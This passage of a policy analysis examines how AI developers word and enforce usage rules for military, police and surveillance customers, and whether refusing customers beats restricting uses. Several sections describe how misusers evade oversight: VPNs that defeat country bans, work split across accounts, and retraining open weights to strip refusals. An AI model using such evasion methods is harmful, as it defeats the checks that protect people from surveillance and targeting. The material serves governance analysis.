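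The sentence about industries is also a weaker promise than it seems. A maker of artillery shells may use Claude for invoices, but not to design, produce or test shells. Klyman treated bans like this as industry restrictions, but noted that an arms manufacturer might negotiate its own contract.

Microsoft's code has a different weakness. It is so broad that Microsoft has to decide which harms count. The code forbids customers to use the services "in any manner that can inflict harm on individuals, organizations, or society". Read literally, that would stop an army from planning an attack and a landlord from drafting an eviction notice. Microsoft cannot mean the ban literally, because it has accepted Pentagon terms that allow all lawful uses.

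Google's and xAI's public rules contain fewer contradictions, mostly because they are short. That makes them easier to apply, but customers learn little from them about which military or police work each company would refuse.

Developers of open-weight models can contradict themselves too. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) lists two sets of terms for Alibaba's Qwen models: a usage policy that restricts high-risk uses and the Apache licence, which permits any use. Qwen's model cards, the descriptions that accompany the models, do not mention the policy, so a company could read everything that comes with Qwen without learning of the restrictions. The paper also records a ban on military use in DeepSeek's licence, but the licence for DeepSeek's R1 has no such ban, so whether military use is allowed depends on the model.

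### What changes when someone else sells the model

Cloud providers have their own usage policies, which differ from the developers'. Klyman pointed out that a provider could enforce each developer's policy separately or write one policy to cover them all, but he found little evidence that providers had built the tools for either approach. A single policy would have to apply the strictest rule on every subject to every model, which would make some models less useful than their developers intended.

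Under the 2026 terms for Foundry, Microsoft's service for offering models from many developers, Microsoft's code of conduct applies even to models that Microsoft does not itself sell. Anthropic's policy also applies to customers who use Claude through a cloud provider. Those customers must follow both its policy and the provider's, and the stricter rule applies where they differ.

The rules for using OpenAI's models can be looser or stricter depending on which company sells them. Optro, a software vendor, builds its AI features on OpenAI models hosted on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2025) lists two Microsoft documents as the rules for those features and none from OpenAI. If no other rules apply, the police department no longer needs approval for its incident summaries, because Microsoft's code allows them. But the intelligence agency can no longer apply, because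 the code forbids ongoing surveillance without consent. OpenAI's private contract with Microsoft may add conditions that neither customer can see.

A seller can also pass on outdated rules. In November 2025 Databricks, a data platform, gave its customers a copy of OpenAI's usage policy that did not yet require approval for law enforcement. A police analyst who still relied on that copy would not know that the summaries now need approval.

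Contractors add another set of terms. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid business customers from letting their end users break OpenAI's policies. According to xAI, one of its customer agreements instead requires the customer to include an acceptable use policy in its contracts with end users. The police department might therefore be reading a policy that its software supplier wrote. The supplier could forbid face matching that xAI's terms would allow, because it also sells to hospitals and wants to avoid a scandal. The department would probably blame xAI for the refusal.

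### Public text and private practice

Anthropic's public policy forbids battlefield management and breaking into computer systems without the owner's permission. Yet AI Spectrum India reports that Anthropic has said US defence and intelligence agencies use Claude for operational planning and cyber operations. Tailored government terms allow these uses, so Anthropic is not breaking its own rules, but outsiders can learn very little from the public policy about what the US government does with Claude. In the first version of his comparison, Klyman warned that private contracts let a company and its clients know where its models are used, while regulators and the public may assume that the published policy describes every use.

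Companies also depart from their cautious public wording when serving ordinary customers. Davidson and colleagues note that OpenAI's service terms said its products were not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. But in January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness.

OpenAI does not treat a usage policy as enough for military work. When it announced its Pentagon agreement, it criticised other laboratories for relying on usage policies as their main safeguard in national security deployments, and said its own approach protected better against unacceptable use. The contract and technical safeguards therefore matter more than the public rules, but outsiders can see much less of them.

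### Whether the vagueness is deliberate

Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, argues that the leading AI companies have no coherent policies on military use and that their public descriptions of permitted uses are "vague by design". She wants companies to be much more open with the public and with their own staff.

Shoker's best example is a Pentagon trial of drone swarms. Bloomberg reported that the trial used OpenAI's models, and on 12 February 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said that any use of the company's open models there would have to comply with its usage policy. Shoker describes a tool that turns speech into digital instructions. The policy forbids the tool if it counts as part of the weapon it helps to direct, but allows it if OpenAI judges the model separately from the weapon, since the tool then only converts speech. The spokesperson's statement was compatible with both readings.

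Shoker also distrusts assurances that a technology is not "offensive" or "kinetic", the military term for physical force. In 2018, Google described its object detection software for Project Maven as non-offensive, although it helped analysts find things that a drone might later strike. Shoker writes that the trigger is the part of an autonomous weapon that involves the least AI.

Shoker advised on OpenAI's military policies, so her opinion about motives deserves attention. But she says she draws only on public reporting, and she offers no document showing that anyone chose vague words to keep options open. Lawyers also write vaguely out of caution, or because colleagues could not agree. The vagueness is easier to establish, since anyone who applies the policy to the speech tool can get two answers.

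The argument for flexible wording is that nobody can list every military use in advance. A ban on anything connected to a weapon would stop a model from translating a drone's maintenance warnings, while a ban on firing alone would still let it choose the targets. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to cars, surgery and software without rewriting it, and OpenAI's planned "case law" relies on the same idea. A detailed list also helps customers who want to design a product just outside it.

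This defence works only if the company decides new cases and explains its decisions. In one such case, the drone trial, OpenAI said publicly that its policy applied, but not whether a speech tool for armed drones counts as weapons use. It could have answered that without revealing anything about the trial. It could also have worded its policy more precisely. Anthropic's current policy forbids operating software components for weapons, including for targeting and engagement, which rules out the speech tool for any customer without tailored terms.

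## How companies enforce the rules

To enforce even a clearly worded rule, a company has to learn who the customer is, see what the customer does with the model, decide whether that breaks the rule, and cut the customer off. Companies usually fail at the first three steps because they lack evidence, but they may fail at the last because they don't want to lose the customer, even when they have all the evidence they need.

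### Learning who the customer is

When someone opens an ordinary account, the developer typically gets an email address, a phone number or payment card, and the user's IP address. These details help identify the user's country, but they give much less information about the user's employer and none about who owns it. To apply an ownership rule, the developer also needs company registers and shareholder records.

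Identity checks only partly help companies enforce their rules. In spring 2026 Anthropic was introducing them for "a few use cases", according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. These checks can show who opened an account, but not whether that person is the one using it or is working for a barred company. Resellers can also have customers the developer doesn't know about.

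Users can also hide their location with VPNs. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Russian propagandists it banned in October 2026 had connected through VPNs (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

A company can check automatically for accounts that secretly belong to barred customers, but these are so rare that even an accurate check can flag more legitimate accounts than barred ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a company's 1,000,000 accounts belong to barred customers, and that its check flags 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The check would flag 950 barred accounts and 9,990 legitimate ones.

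| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred accounts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other accounts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All accounts | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 9 per cent of the flags are correct. If the company closed every flagged account, it would lose more than ten legitimate customers for each barred customer it removed. For half the flags to be correct, it would have to reduce wrong flags from 1 per cent of legitimate accounts to about 0.1 per cent.

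Companies usually deal with mistaken flags by checking the flagged accounts again. At 20 minutes per flag, a human review of the 10,940 flags would take about 3,650 hours, or roughly two people's work for a year. A second automatic check would be cheaper. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, about 900 barred accounts and 100 legitimate ones would remain flagged, so 90 per cent of the remaining flags would be correct. But the mistakes of two checks are usually related. For example, a Chinese student in Berlin who uses a VPN and pays with her uncle's card might fail both checks for the same reasons.

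A check's flags are more likely to be correct when barred customers make up a larger share of the group being checked. Suppose 10,000 accounts apply for a sensitive capability and 500 of them are barred. A check that catches 95% of barred customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 475 correct flags and 95 wrong ones. This is a practical advantage of verified access and prior approval, provided that barred customers apply and can't get what they want from an ordinary account.

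### Seeing what the customer does

To enforce a use-based rule, the developer needs to see the prompts and answers, or at least a summary of them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two sources of evidence, the company's own detection systems and user reports. User reports help when somebody sees the harmful output, but someone a customer is secretly tracking doesn't know there is anything to report.

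Automatic detection works best when the forbidden material looks the same every time. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material, 12,614 of them after its software matched an upload to the digital fingerprint of a known image. Nobody can compile such fingerprints for mass surveillance or targeting. To detect those uses, companies rely on classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise suspicious requests, and on staff who read what the classifiers flag.

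A customer's prompts can also reveal who the customer is. The Russian operators mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, and the Iranian ones used it to draft internal reports about their campaign. An operation can disguise its location fairly easily, but it gets little use out of a model without describing some of its work.

A careful customer can still split a job among several accounts or AI companies, so that no AI company sees more than a harmless piece. Some business customers also have contracts under which the AI company deletes their prompts almost immediately. This protects trade secrets and patients' records, but it leaves the AI company with very little to examine if a journalist later reports that a customer broke the rules.

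### Deciding that a rule was broken

Suppose an account asks Claude to match 200 names to home addresses. The user may be a wedding planner mailing invitations or a contractor looking for people ICE wants to arrest. Anthropic's ban on tracking people depends partly on whether they consented, and the prompt contains no evidence that they did. A reviewer can look at the account's other requests or ask the customer, who may lie.

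Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. It banned another 11.4 million between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), or about 63,000 a day, which suggests that software, rather than people reviewing each account, made most of the decisions.

The earlier totals were 1.1 million for the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic (2025), and 690,000 for the first half of 2025, according to a later update by Anthropic (2025). It's unclear whether the nearly eightfold rise in 2026 reflects a wave of misuse or a crackdown, because Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of accounts, and one spammer can open thousands. Anthropic has also changed its description of the bans, which until mid-2025 mentioned only breaches of the usage policy but now also covers breaches of its terms of service and its list of supported regions. It gives no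 breakdown by reason, so the 11.4 million could include many Chinese-owned firms or hardly any.

Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans are mistakes. In the second half of 2025, banned users made 52,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, about 3 per cent. In the first half of 2026 it reversed 42,000 out of 398,000, or nearly 11 per cent. If the reversed bans were the only mistakes, fewer than one in 250 of Anthropic's bans was wrong. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong just as often as those that were appealed, about 1.2 million were wrong. The true number is probably between these estimates, because people who think they are innocent are more likely to appeal, though many of them must give up or move to another chatbot.

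### The state-linked accounts of autumn 2026

Threat reports describe a few cases in detail but don't show how many there are in total. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report* that the cases included surveillance, weapons software and copying of Claude's abilities, with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

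Basu (2026) reports in *Anthropic report* that one Iran-linked operation used Claude to help target American naval forces. Another group, whose activity matched that of hackers Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. The group broke into hotel Wi-Fi providers and redirected travellers to computers it controlled. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the report does not disclose how much misuse Anthropic detects overall.

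OpenAI's cases mostly involved propaganda. In August it banned accounts from Russia that promoted a supposed expert institute in Israel, a case it described in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). On 8 October it announced two more sets of bans in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. One covered Russian operators who ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. The other covered Iranian operators who invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names.

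OpenAI suggested which organisation might be behind the Russian campaign but did not formally attribute it, and it did not identify the Iranians. It had enough evidence to close the accounts, because deceptive propaganda breaks its rules whoever pays for it, but proving that a particular ministry was the customer would have required much more.

Both companies exclude Russia and Iran, but their country lists failed to keep these users out, and the companies caught them by monitoring their activity. Detection took a while. The Iranian articles that OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT throughout. The reports don't show how many would-be users the country lists stopped, or how many got in unnoticed.

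A ban doesn't always end an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence campaign that Anthropic had exposed. OpenAI linked the campaign to an actor it had disrupted the year before. It made the connection because Anthropic had published details, which is a good argument for companies to share them.

### Cutting the customer off

Closing an account is the most severe sanction. Anthropic's policy also lets the company slow down or suspend a customer's access, or block or alter particular answers, according to ConductAtlas. These milder sanctions matter most with business customers. If a hospital group's software supplier breaks a rule for one client, cutting off the supplier also takes the software away from every hospital.

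Suspension may also come too late. It stops future requests, but the customer keeps the translations, target lists or code it already has. A customer that stored data with the supplier can move it elsewhere once it expects to be suspended. Microsoft faced this problem in 2025, in the best-documented case of a technology company cutting off part of a government customer.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

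Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit, roughly comparable to America's National Security Agency. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reports that in late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate, customised area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The article was part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew news site Local Call in August 2025. The reporters interviewed 11 Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, and the Guardian obtained leaked Microsoft documents.

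Unit 8200 had been able to store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, and Azure let it store those of millions of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to roughly 200 million hours of audio, though the documents did not show how much of it belonged to the unit. Three Israeli intelligence sources said the unit had used the calls to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the project had also saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks, and the army said it acted under international law to counter terrorism.

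Microsoft denied knowing that the unit stored civilians' calls on its cloud. It said its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes.

Earlier in 2025 the Associated Press reported that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to a text carried by SecurityWeek. Microsoft had already investigated once, with an outside firm, by interviewing dozens of employees and reading documents. In May Microsoft (2025) announced that they had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms. But Microsoft also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on clouds that other companies ran, so the finding covered only part of what the ministry might have been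 doing.

On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft began a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Neither the lawyers nor Microsoft opened the ministry's files, because the company had promised its customers privacy. They worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and other business records, which can show how much storage a customer uses but not what it stores.

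That was enough for Microsoft to act. On 25 September its president, Smith (2025), told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This evidence seems to contradict an army statement from August, which denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Without those sources, the investigation would probably have ended in May.

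Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. It discussed the decision with the ministry and let officials present evidence that they had kept to the terms. The rest of the relationship continued. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, lists services the company still provides, including software, professional services, cybersecurity, cloud services and AI services such as translation.

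The translation service shows how hard it is to block one use and allow the others. The Associated Press had reported that the Israeli military transcribes and translates the calls and messages it collects through mass surveillance. Microsoft can forbid the ministry to translate intercepted calls on its cloud, but if Microsoft won't look at customers' content, it will have trouble telling them from ordinary army correspondence.

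Microsoft's decision did not stop the surveillance either. Within days of the August article, the unit appeared to have moved its data out of the Netherlands, and it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Israel/OPT*. Amazon did not comment. If the data went to Amazon under the Project Nimbus contract, Amazon could hardly have followed Microsoft's example, because that contract forbids it to deny service to particular government bodies. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance and probably caused the unit some expense and delay.

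Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called Microsoft's decision an important first step. Human Rights Watch and other groups also asked the company to re-examine every contract with the Israeli authorities. Microsoft closed the inquiry on 4 June 2026 with the same findings as in September. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* objected that nobody had examined the contents of the data, and that the company's account left out staff departures at its Israeli subsidiary. The digital rights group EFF complained that the public had to infer whether the reported dismissal of the subsidiary's head was connected with the investigation.

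Some of Microsoft's own staff, including at its Israeli subsidiary, may have known what the company's reviewers could not see. According to one leaked document, Microsoft engineers were in daily contact with the unit. An intelligence source said that the subsidiary's executives had heard the unit was running out of room for audio files and could easily have guessed what the files were.

In June Microsoft announced that it would review national security contracts more thoroughly before signing them, and described an anonymous channel it had set up for employees to raise concerns. It will also change how it oversees staff who hold security clearances from foreign governments (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). This change could help a great deal, because an employee with a foreign clearance may not be free to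 tell head office what a customer is doing. None of the reforms lets Microsoft inspect a customer's content.

### Classified networks, private servers and open weights

Microsoft chose not to look at its customer's files. A developer whose model runs on someone else's machines often has no such choice.

| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | How it can cut the customer off |
|---|---|---|
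| The developer's own service | Prompts and answers, unless the contract limits this | Close the account |
| Another company's cloud | Often only the volume of use | Usually through the cloud provider |
| A classified cloud with the developer's safeguards, as OpenAI describes | What its classifiers and cleared staff can report | End the contract |
| A classified system the customer controls, as with Claude at the Pentagon | Nothing that users type | Withhold new versions |
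| The customer's own machines, with open weights | Nothing | Sue under the licence |

Classified networks have no connection to the public internet, and only people with a clearance may see what is on them. This secrecy is useful because if prompts about a planned raid were sent back to the developer's office, a foreign spy there could warn the target. But it also keeps the developer from seeing the usual evidence that a customer has broken its rules, or hearing from the journalists and injured parties who might otherwise supply it.

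OpenAI says it can independently verify that the Pentagon respects its red lines. It runs its own safeguards in the classified cloud, updates the classifiers there, and has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved in the work. Each measure restores some visibility, though probably less than "verify" suggests.

A classifier can run inside a classified network and flag or block a request without sending it outside. It is good at detecting explicit violations, such as a request for a list of Americans who criticise the government, but much worse at detecting those that depend on facts outside the prompt. If an analyst uploads a million phone records labelled only with numbers, the software cannot determine whether the callers live in Ohio or Yemen, or whether a court has approved the search. Mistakes are also more dangerous here than in a consumer chatbot, because a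 wrongly blocked request might be about an incoming missile.

Unlike a classifier, cleared staff can ask questions, but they depend on the customer to show them the work, and a few engineers cannot follow what thousands of users do. They may also have to keep details from colleagues without a clearance, including the managers who would decide whether to cut the customer off. In the Unit 8200 affair, the people closest to the customer were apparently not the ones who raised the alarm. OpenAI would do well to give its cleared staff a protected way to report problems to a cleared executive outside the sales team.

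Audit logs record who asked a model for what, and when, so that an inspector can reconstruct misuse months later. They deter a user only if somebody outside the user's unit reads them and the unit cannot edit them. OpenAI accepts in its national security principles that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. It wants government oversight officials to have access in those settings, aided by logs, classifiers and AI tools. An inspector general is probably better placed than a supplier to read the logs, having both the clearance and a legal mandate. But an inspector normally checks whether an agency obeyed the law, and may not care whether it also kept a promise to OpenAI.

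A contract can help a company detect misuse by requiring the customer to keep logs, admit cleared staff and report breaches. It can also limit where the model runs. OpenAI supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud and does not put models on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone. This keeps its models out of weapons that have to work without a radio link. But a drone with a working link could in principle take its orders from a model in a distant data centre, so OpenAI goes too far when it argues that the cloud rule stops its models from powering fully autonomous weapons. To prevent their use in connected weapons, it has to rely on its classifiers, staff and contract.

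Almost none of these enforcement methods are available to a developer that has released a model's weights, and an army that has downloaded the model can retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer can sue if the licence forbids the use, but it first has to hear about the breach from somebody else, as Meta did when Reuters found Chinese military researchers using Llama. Even then, suing a foreign army would achieve little. The developer has more influence over customers who want its help with updates or custom work, and over those who use the model through a cloud company that can suspend them.

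### Cutting off a customer that can retaliate

OpenAI can end its Pentagon contract if the government breaks the terms, though the company does not expect that to happen. A threat to end a contract restrains a customer only if the customer believes the supplier would carry it out.

Microsoft risked fairly little by acting against Unit 8200. The partnership was worth hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to leaked documents from 2023, while Microsoft's revenue is around $280 billion a year. It kept Israel's defense ministry as a customer, and Israel had no means of shutting it out of Microsoft's largest market. Microsoft was also under pressure to act. Employees were disrupting company events, and 60 investors had demanded a review of how it monitors customers who misuse its AI.

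The US government can do far more damage, as it showed when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic had only refused new terms, yet it expected to lose billions of dollars. A supplier that switched off a model during an operation would give officials a much stronger argument for punishing it, and might also violate the June 2026 presidential memo on models that the armed forces depend on. A supplier that discovers a breach by the Pentagon may therefore have to settle for withholding new versions and declining to renew the contract.

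Suppose that ending a contract would cost a company $5 billion in lost sales and retaliation, and that tolerating a breach would cost it $300 million in resignations and lost customers. A company that cares mainly about money will tolerate the breach, and officials can predict this. The threat of a smaller sanction is more credible. If the contract lets the company suspend one programme, with notice and time to move urgent work elsewhere, the suspension might cost $100 million, which is less than the cost of tolerating the breach. Officials would also have less reason to treat the suspension as hostile.

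A customer would also gain less by punishing one supplier and moving to another if competing suppliers had the same rights. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI laboratory, which could have had this effect if the other laboratories had wanted them. Retaliation would be harder to justify if an independent inspector established the breach, because officials could not so easily dismiss the finding as a chief executive's opinion.

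Without such arrangements, companies will tend to enforce their rules most strictly against customers who cannot retaliate. Microsoft spent seven weeks on the matter, used an outside law firm and talked to the ministry before it disabled some of Unit 8200's services. Some of that care was justified, because a mistaken cut-off could have disrupted work that protects people from attack. But a small surveillance contractor that a classifier had flagged for the same conduct would probably have lost its account before it could contest the decision.

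## Whether refusing customers works better than restricting uses

If a company expects that cutting off a customer later would be too costly, it can refuse the customer before the first sale. But it then also loses the customer's harmless business, and the customer may buy from a competitor. Selling with limits on use keeps the harmless business, but the limits do little if the company never learns that the customer has broken them.

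### The case for refusing customers

The argument for a customer-based restriction, or customer rule, has three premises:

1. A supplier can check who a customer is more easily than what the customer does.
2. A supplier cannot supervise some customers at all.
3. A clear line resists gradual loosening.

A supplier can check a customer's identity once, before signing a contract, using documents that someone else has already verified. It has to keep judging requests throughout the contract to check the customer's conduct. A defence ministry also has trouble hiding its identity, since it usually buys through formal procurement.

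Front companies are much harder to detect, however, and a supplier can only sort customers by facts it has collected. That is why every customer lost access to Claude Fable 5 when the US government ordered access suspended for foreign nationals in June 2026. Hundreds of millions of people could use the model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig now advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

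The claim that suppliers cannot supervise how their models are used is strongest for classified networks and open-weight models. If the supplier cannot see any of the use, a restriction on uses is only a promise by the customer. This is a reason to refuse those kinds of deployment, but not necessarily to refuse the customer. A company could keep its model off an army's classified network and still let the army use an ordinary account for tasks such as planning canteens.

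A ban on selling to armies is hard to loosen gradually, because a company has either sold to one or it hasn't. A company can stretch a requirement for "appropriate human judgement" a little with each new weapon, without any single step looking like a reversal. A clear rule can still be deleted quickly, as OpenAI did with "military and warfare" in 2024, but outsiders noticed that deletion within days, so a clear rule makes loosening visible. Restrictions on use can be just as clear. Google's old pledge not to build weapons was one example, and its removal was equally public.

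### The case for restricting uses

Supporters of use-based restrictions point out that most of any agency's work is harmless. An army, for example, pays wages, cooks meals, repairs lorries and treats the sick, and a supplier that refuses the army as a customer also refuses to help with this work.

Critics of use restrictions argue that helping a customer with harmless work frees people and money for harmful work. For example, a secret police force that automates its payroll can move the clerks to reading people's letters. This objection is serious when the agency's main work is abuse, but weaker for an ordinary army, which is unlikely to reassign payroll clerks to flying drones.

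Supporters of restricting uses point out that a ban on some categories of customer misses harmful users outside them. A ban on police customers, for example, doesn't stop a stalker or a private investigator from tracking someone much as a police force does. But a stalker usually follows one person, while an interior ministry can follow a city and jail the people it finds, so a category with very few customers can account for most of the harm.

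The last premise, that refused customers find other suppliers, is true, but it also weakens the case for restricting uses. After Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon two uses, the Pentagon moved nearly all its classified work to other suppliers. Losing a supplier can still delay a customer's work, make it more expensive or lower its quality, so a refusal may do some good even when it doesn't stop the work.

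OpenAI also argues for keeping agencies as customers because working with them can help them recognise risks, write better guidance and identify uses for which AI is not yet reliable enough. A supplier that refuses an agency has no such influence. But outsiders can rarely tell how much influence a supplier has, and a supplier with a contract to protect has a strong incentive to overestimate it.

### A simple model

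A customer rule blocks a share c × s of harmful use, where c is the share that comes from the barred category and s is the accuracy of the screening. A use rule blocks a share v × d × w, where v is the share of harmful use the developer can see, d is the share of that visible use it recognises as a breach, and w is the share of recognised breaches it is willing to act on.

The figures in this example are invented. If the barred category of customers accounts for 60 per cent of harmful use and screening catches 90 per cent of that, refusing those customers blocks 54 per cent of harmful use (0.6 × 0.9). If a developer restricts uses instead, and it recognises 80 per cent of the breaches it can see and acts on 90 per cent of those, the result depends on how much it can see. In a closed system, such as a classified network, it sees 20 per cent of harmful use and blocks 14.4 per cent (0.2 × 0.8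 × 0.9). In an open system, such as its own online service, it sees 95 per cent and blocks 68.4 per cent (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9).

Restricting uses works better than refusing customers once the developer can see 75 per cent of harmful use. The developer's willingness to act on breaches matters almost as much. In the open system, restricting uses works less well than refusing customers if the developer acts on fewer than about 71 per cent of the breaches it recognises, which could easily happen when the customer can retaliate. In the closed system, refusing customers works better unless the barred category of customers accounts for less than 16 per cent of harmful use.

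Both rules also stop some harmless work. To compare that loss with the harmful use they stop, we can score all harmful use as 100 points and all customers' harmless work as 200, including 20 from the barred category. The customer rule stops 90 per cent of the barred category's harmless work, or 18 points. The use rule wrongly blocks, say, 2 per cent of the harmless work the developer can see.

| | Customer rule | Use rule, closed system | Use rule, open system |
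|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful use blocked | 54 | 14.4 | 68.4 |
| Harmless work lost | 18 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Net benefit | 36 | 13.6 | 64.6 |
| Net benefit if the barred category's harmless work is worth 50 | 9 | 13.6 | 64.6 |
| Net benefit after some customers switch supplier | 1.8 | 3.7 | 17.5 |

In the closed system, refusing customers at first scores better than restricting uses, with 36 points against 13.6. Restricting uses becomes better if the refused customers' harmless work is worth more than about 45 points.

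The ranking also reverses in the last row, which returns to the original 20 points but assumes that 70 per cent of the blocked harmful use moves to another supplier and only 20 per cent of the lost harmless work does. That is plausible when an army will pay to rebuild its targeting software on a rival's model but its hospitals do not replace the tools they lose. If harmful and harmless work moved at the same rate, every figure would shrink by the same proportion and the ranking would not change.

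The model treats its factors as independent, but they are related. The customers on classified networks are often the ones a company least wants to offend, so low visibility and low willingness tend to occur together. Screening probably misses the most determined customers, who may do the most harm. Refusing a customer also takes some willingness, since the company has to turn down the sale, but mainly at the start, before the company depends on the revenue.

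Another of the model's assumptions is that a supplier that restricts a use loses only that use. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon shows that a customer may leave altogether, and the supplier then loses the customer's harmless work as well.

### Export controls

Export controls have restricted both customers and uses for decades. American exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List, whatever the buyer wants them for. Separate end-use rules require a licence for any buyer if the exporter knows the goods will be used for certain purposes, such as making missiles or chemical weapons.

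The US Commerce Department added the Chinese telecoms company Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019. Huawei's revenue still grew by 19 per cent that year, partly because it had stockpiled parts and could buy from foreign factories. In 2020 the department extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made with American technology. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand that November, and its revenue fell by nearly 29 per cent in 2021. The listing therefore harmed Huawei most after the government had cut off its other suppliers.

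The effect did not last. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that was itself on the Entity List. Intermediaries were another way round the rule. In 2024 researchers took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Another Chinese firm, Sophgo, had reportedly ordered the chip, but it denied doing any business with Huawei.

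End-use rules depend on inspections, which the buyer's government can obstruct. In October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that it would put a buyer on a list of unverified firms if the buyer's government blocked a check for 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60 days. China soon allowed more inspections, and by December the department had removed about two dozen Chinese firms from the unverified list. The threat to restrict the buyers made the rules on use enforceable. An AI company could similarly tell an agency that it will renew the contract only if an independent inspector can read the logs.

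Governments have to make the right decision before they approve a chip export, because they can rarely recall a chip that has crossed the border. A company that hosts its AI model can suspend a customer's access, so mistakenly accepting a customer does less harm. If customers can download the model's weights, the company can rarely recall them, just as with an exported chip.

### Closed bank accounts

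After large penalties for lax controls on money laundering, including HSBC's $1.9 billion settlement in 2012, many banks closed the accounts of whole categories of customer. They did this even though they can see every payment a customer makes, which should make them well placed to restrict uses instead. Money transmitters, which send migrants' wages home, were among the worst affected. Monitoring a small transmitter's payments could cost a bank more than the account earned, so the bank had a financial reason to refuse even an honest one.

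Merchants Bank of California, which handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed money transmitters' accounts in February 2015. Families in Somalia relied on the money for food and school fees. Transmitters later told US government auditors that they had resorted to couriers carrying cash. There is no good measure of how much money laundering the closures stopped, but cash is harder to trace than a bank transfer, so the closures probably left the authorities with fewer transactions they could trace.

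Banks also met political resistance. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance, after complaints that banks were turning away lawful customers over their politics or industry.

An AI company might refuse small charities in unstable countries because checking them costs more than they pay, which is also why banks refused money transmitters. Such a refusal is poor evidence that the customers are dangerous. Customers refused by every hosted service can still run an open-weight model, whose use its developer can hardly monitor.

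### Drugs for executions

Drug makers first tried to keep their products out of executions by asking prisons to stop using them. Abbott Laboratories made this request to American prison departments in 2001 about its anaesthetic sodium thiopental, according to *Lethal Injection Then and Now* (Lain, 2026). Prisons could still get what they needed because the drug industry kept little control over distribution.

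Refusal began to work when European governments became involved. Hospira, the only American maker of thiopental, moved production to Italy, where the authorities demanded assurances that the drug would not be used in executions. Hospira could not give them and stopped making it, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Demise of a death drug* (2011). Because Hospira could not reliably tell which customers would use the drug for executions, the restriction on that one use ended supply to every customer, including hospitals that used thiopental as an anaesthetic.

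Britain banned exports of thiopental to the United States, and in December 2011 the European Union imposed controls on execution drugs more widely. Every major manufacturer of these drugs then adopted tight distribution controls and end-user agreements, with Pfizer the last to do so in 2016. Investors also applied pressure, and Mylan lost $70 million of investment when it couldn't guarantee that its products wouldn't be used in executions. Gibson and Lain (2015), in *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace*, conclude that European governments did more to bring about the change than the industry's own norms did.

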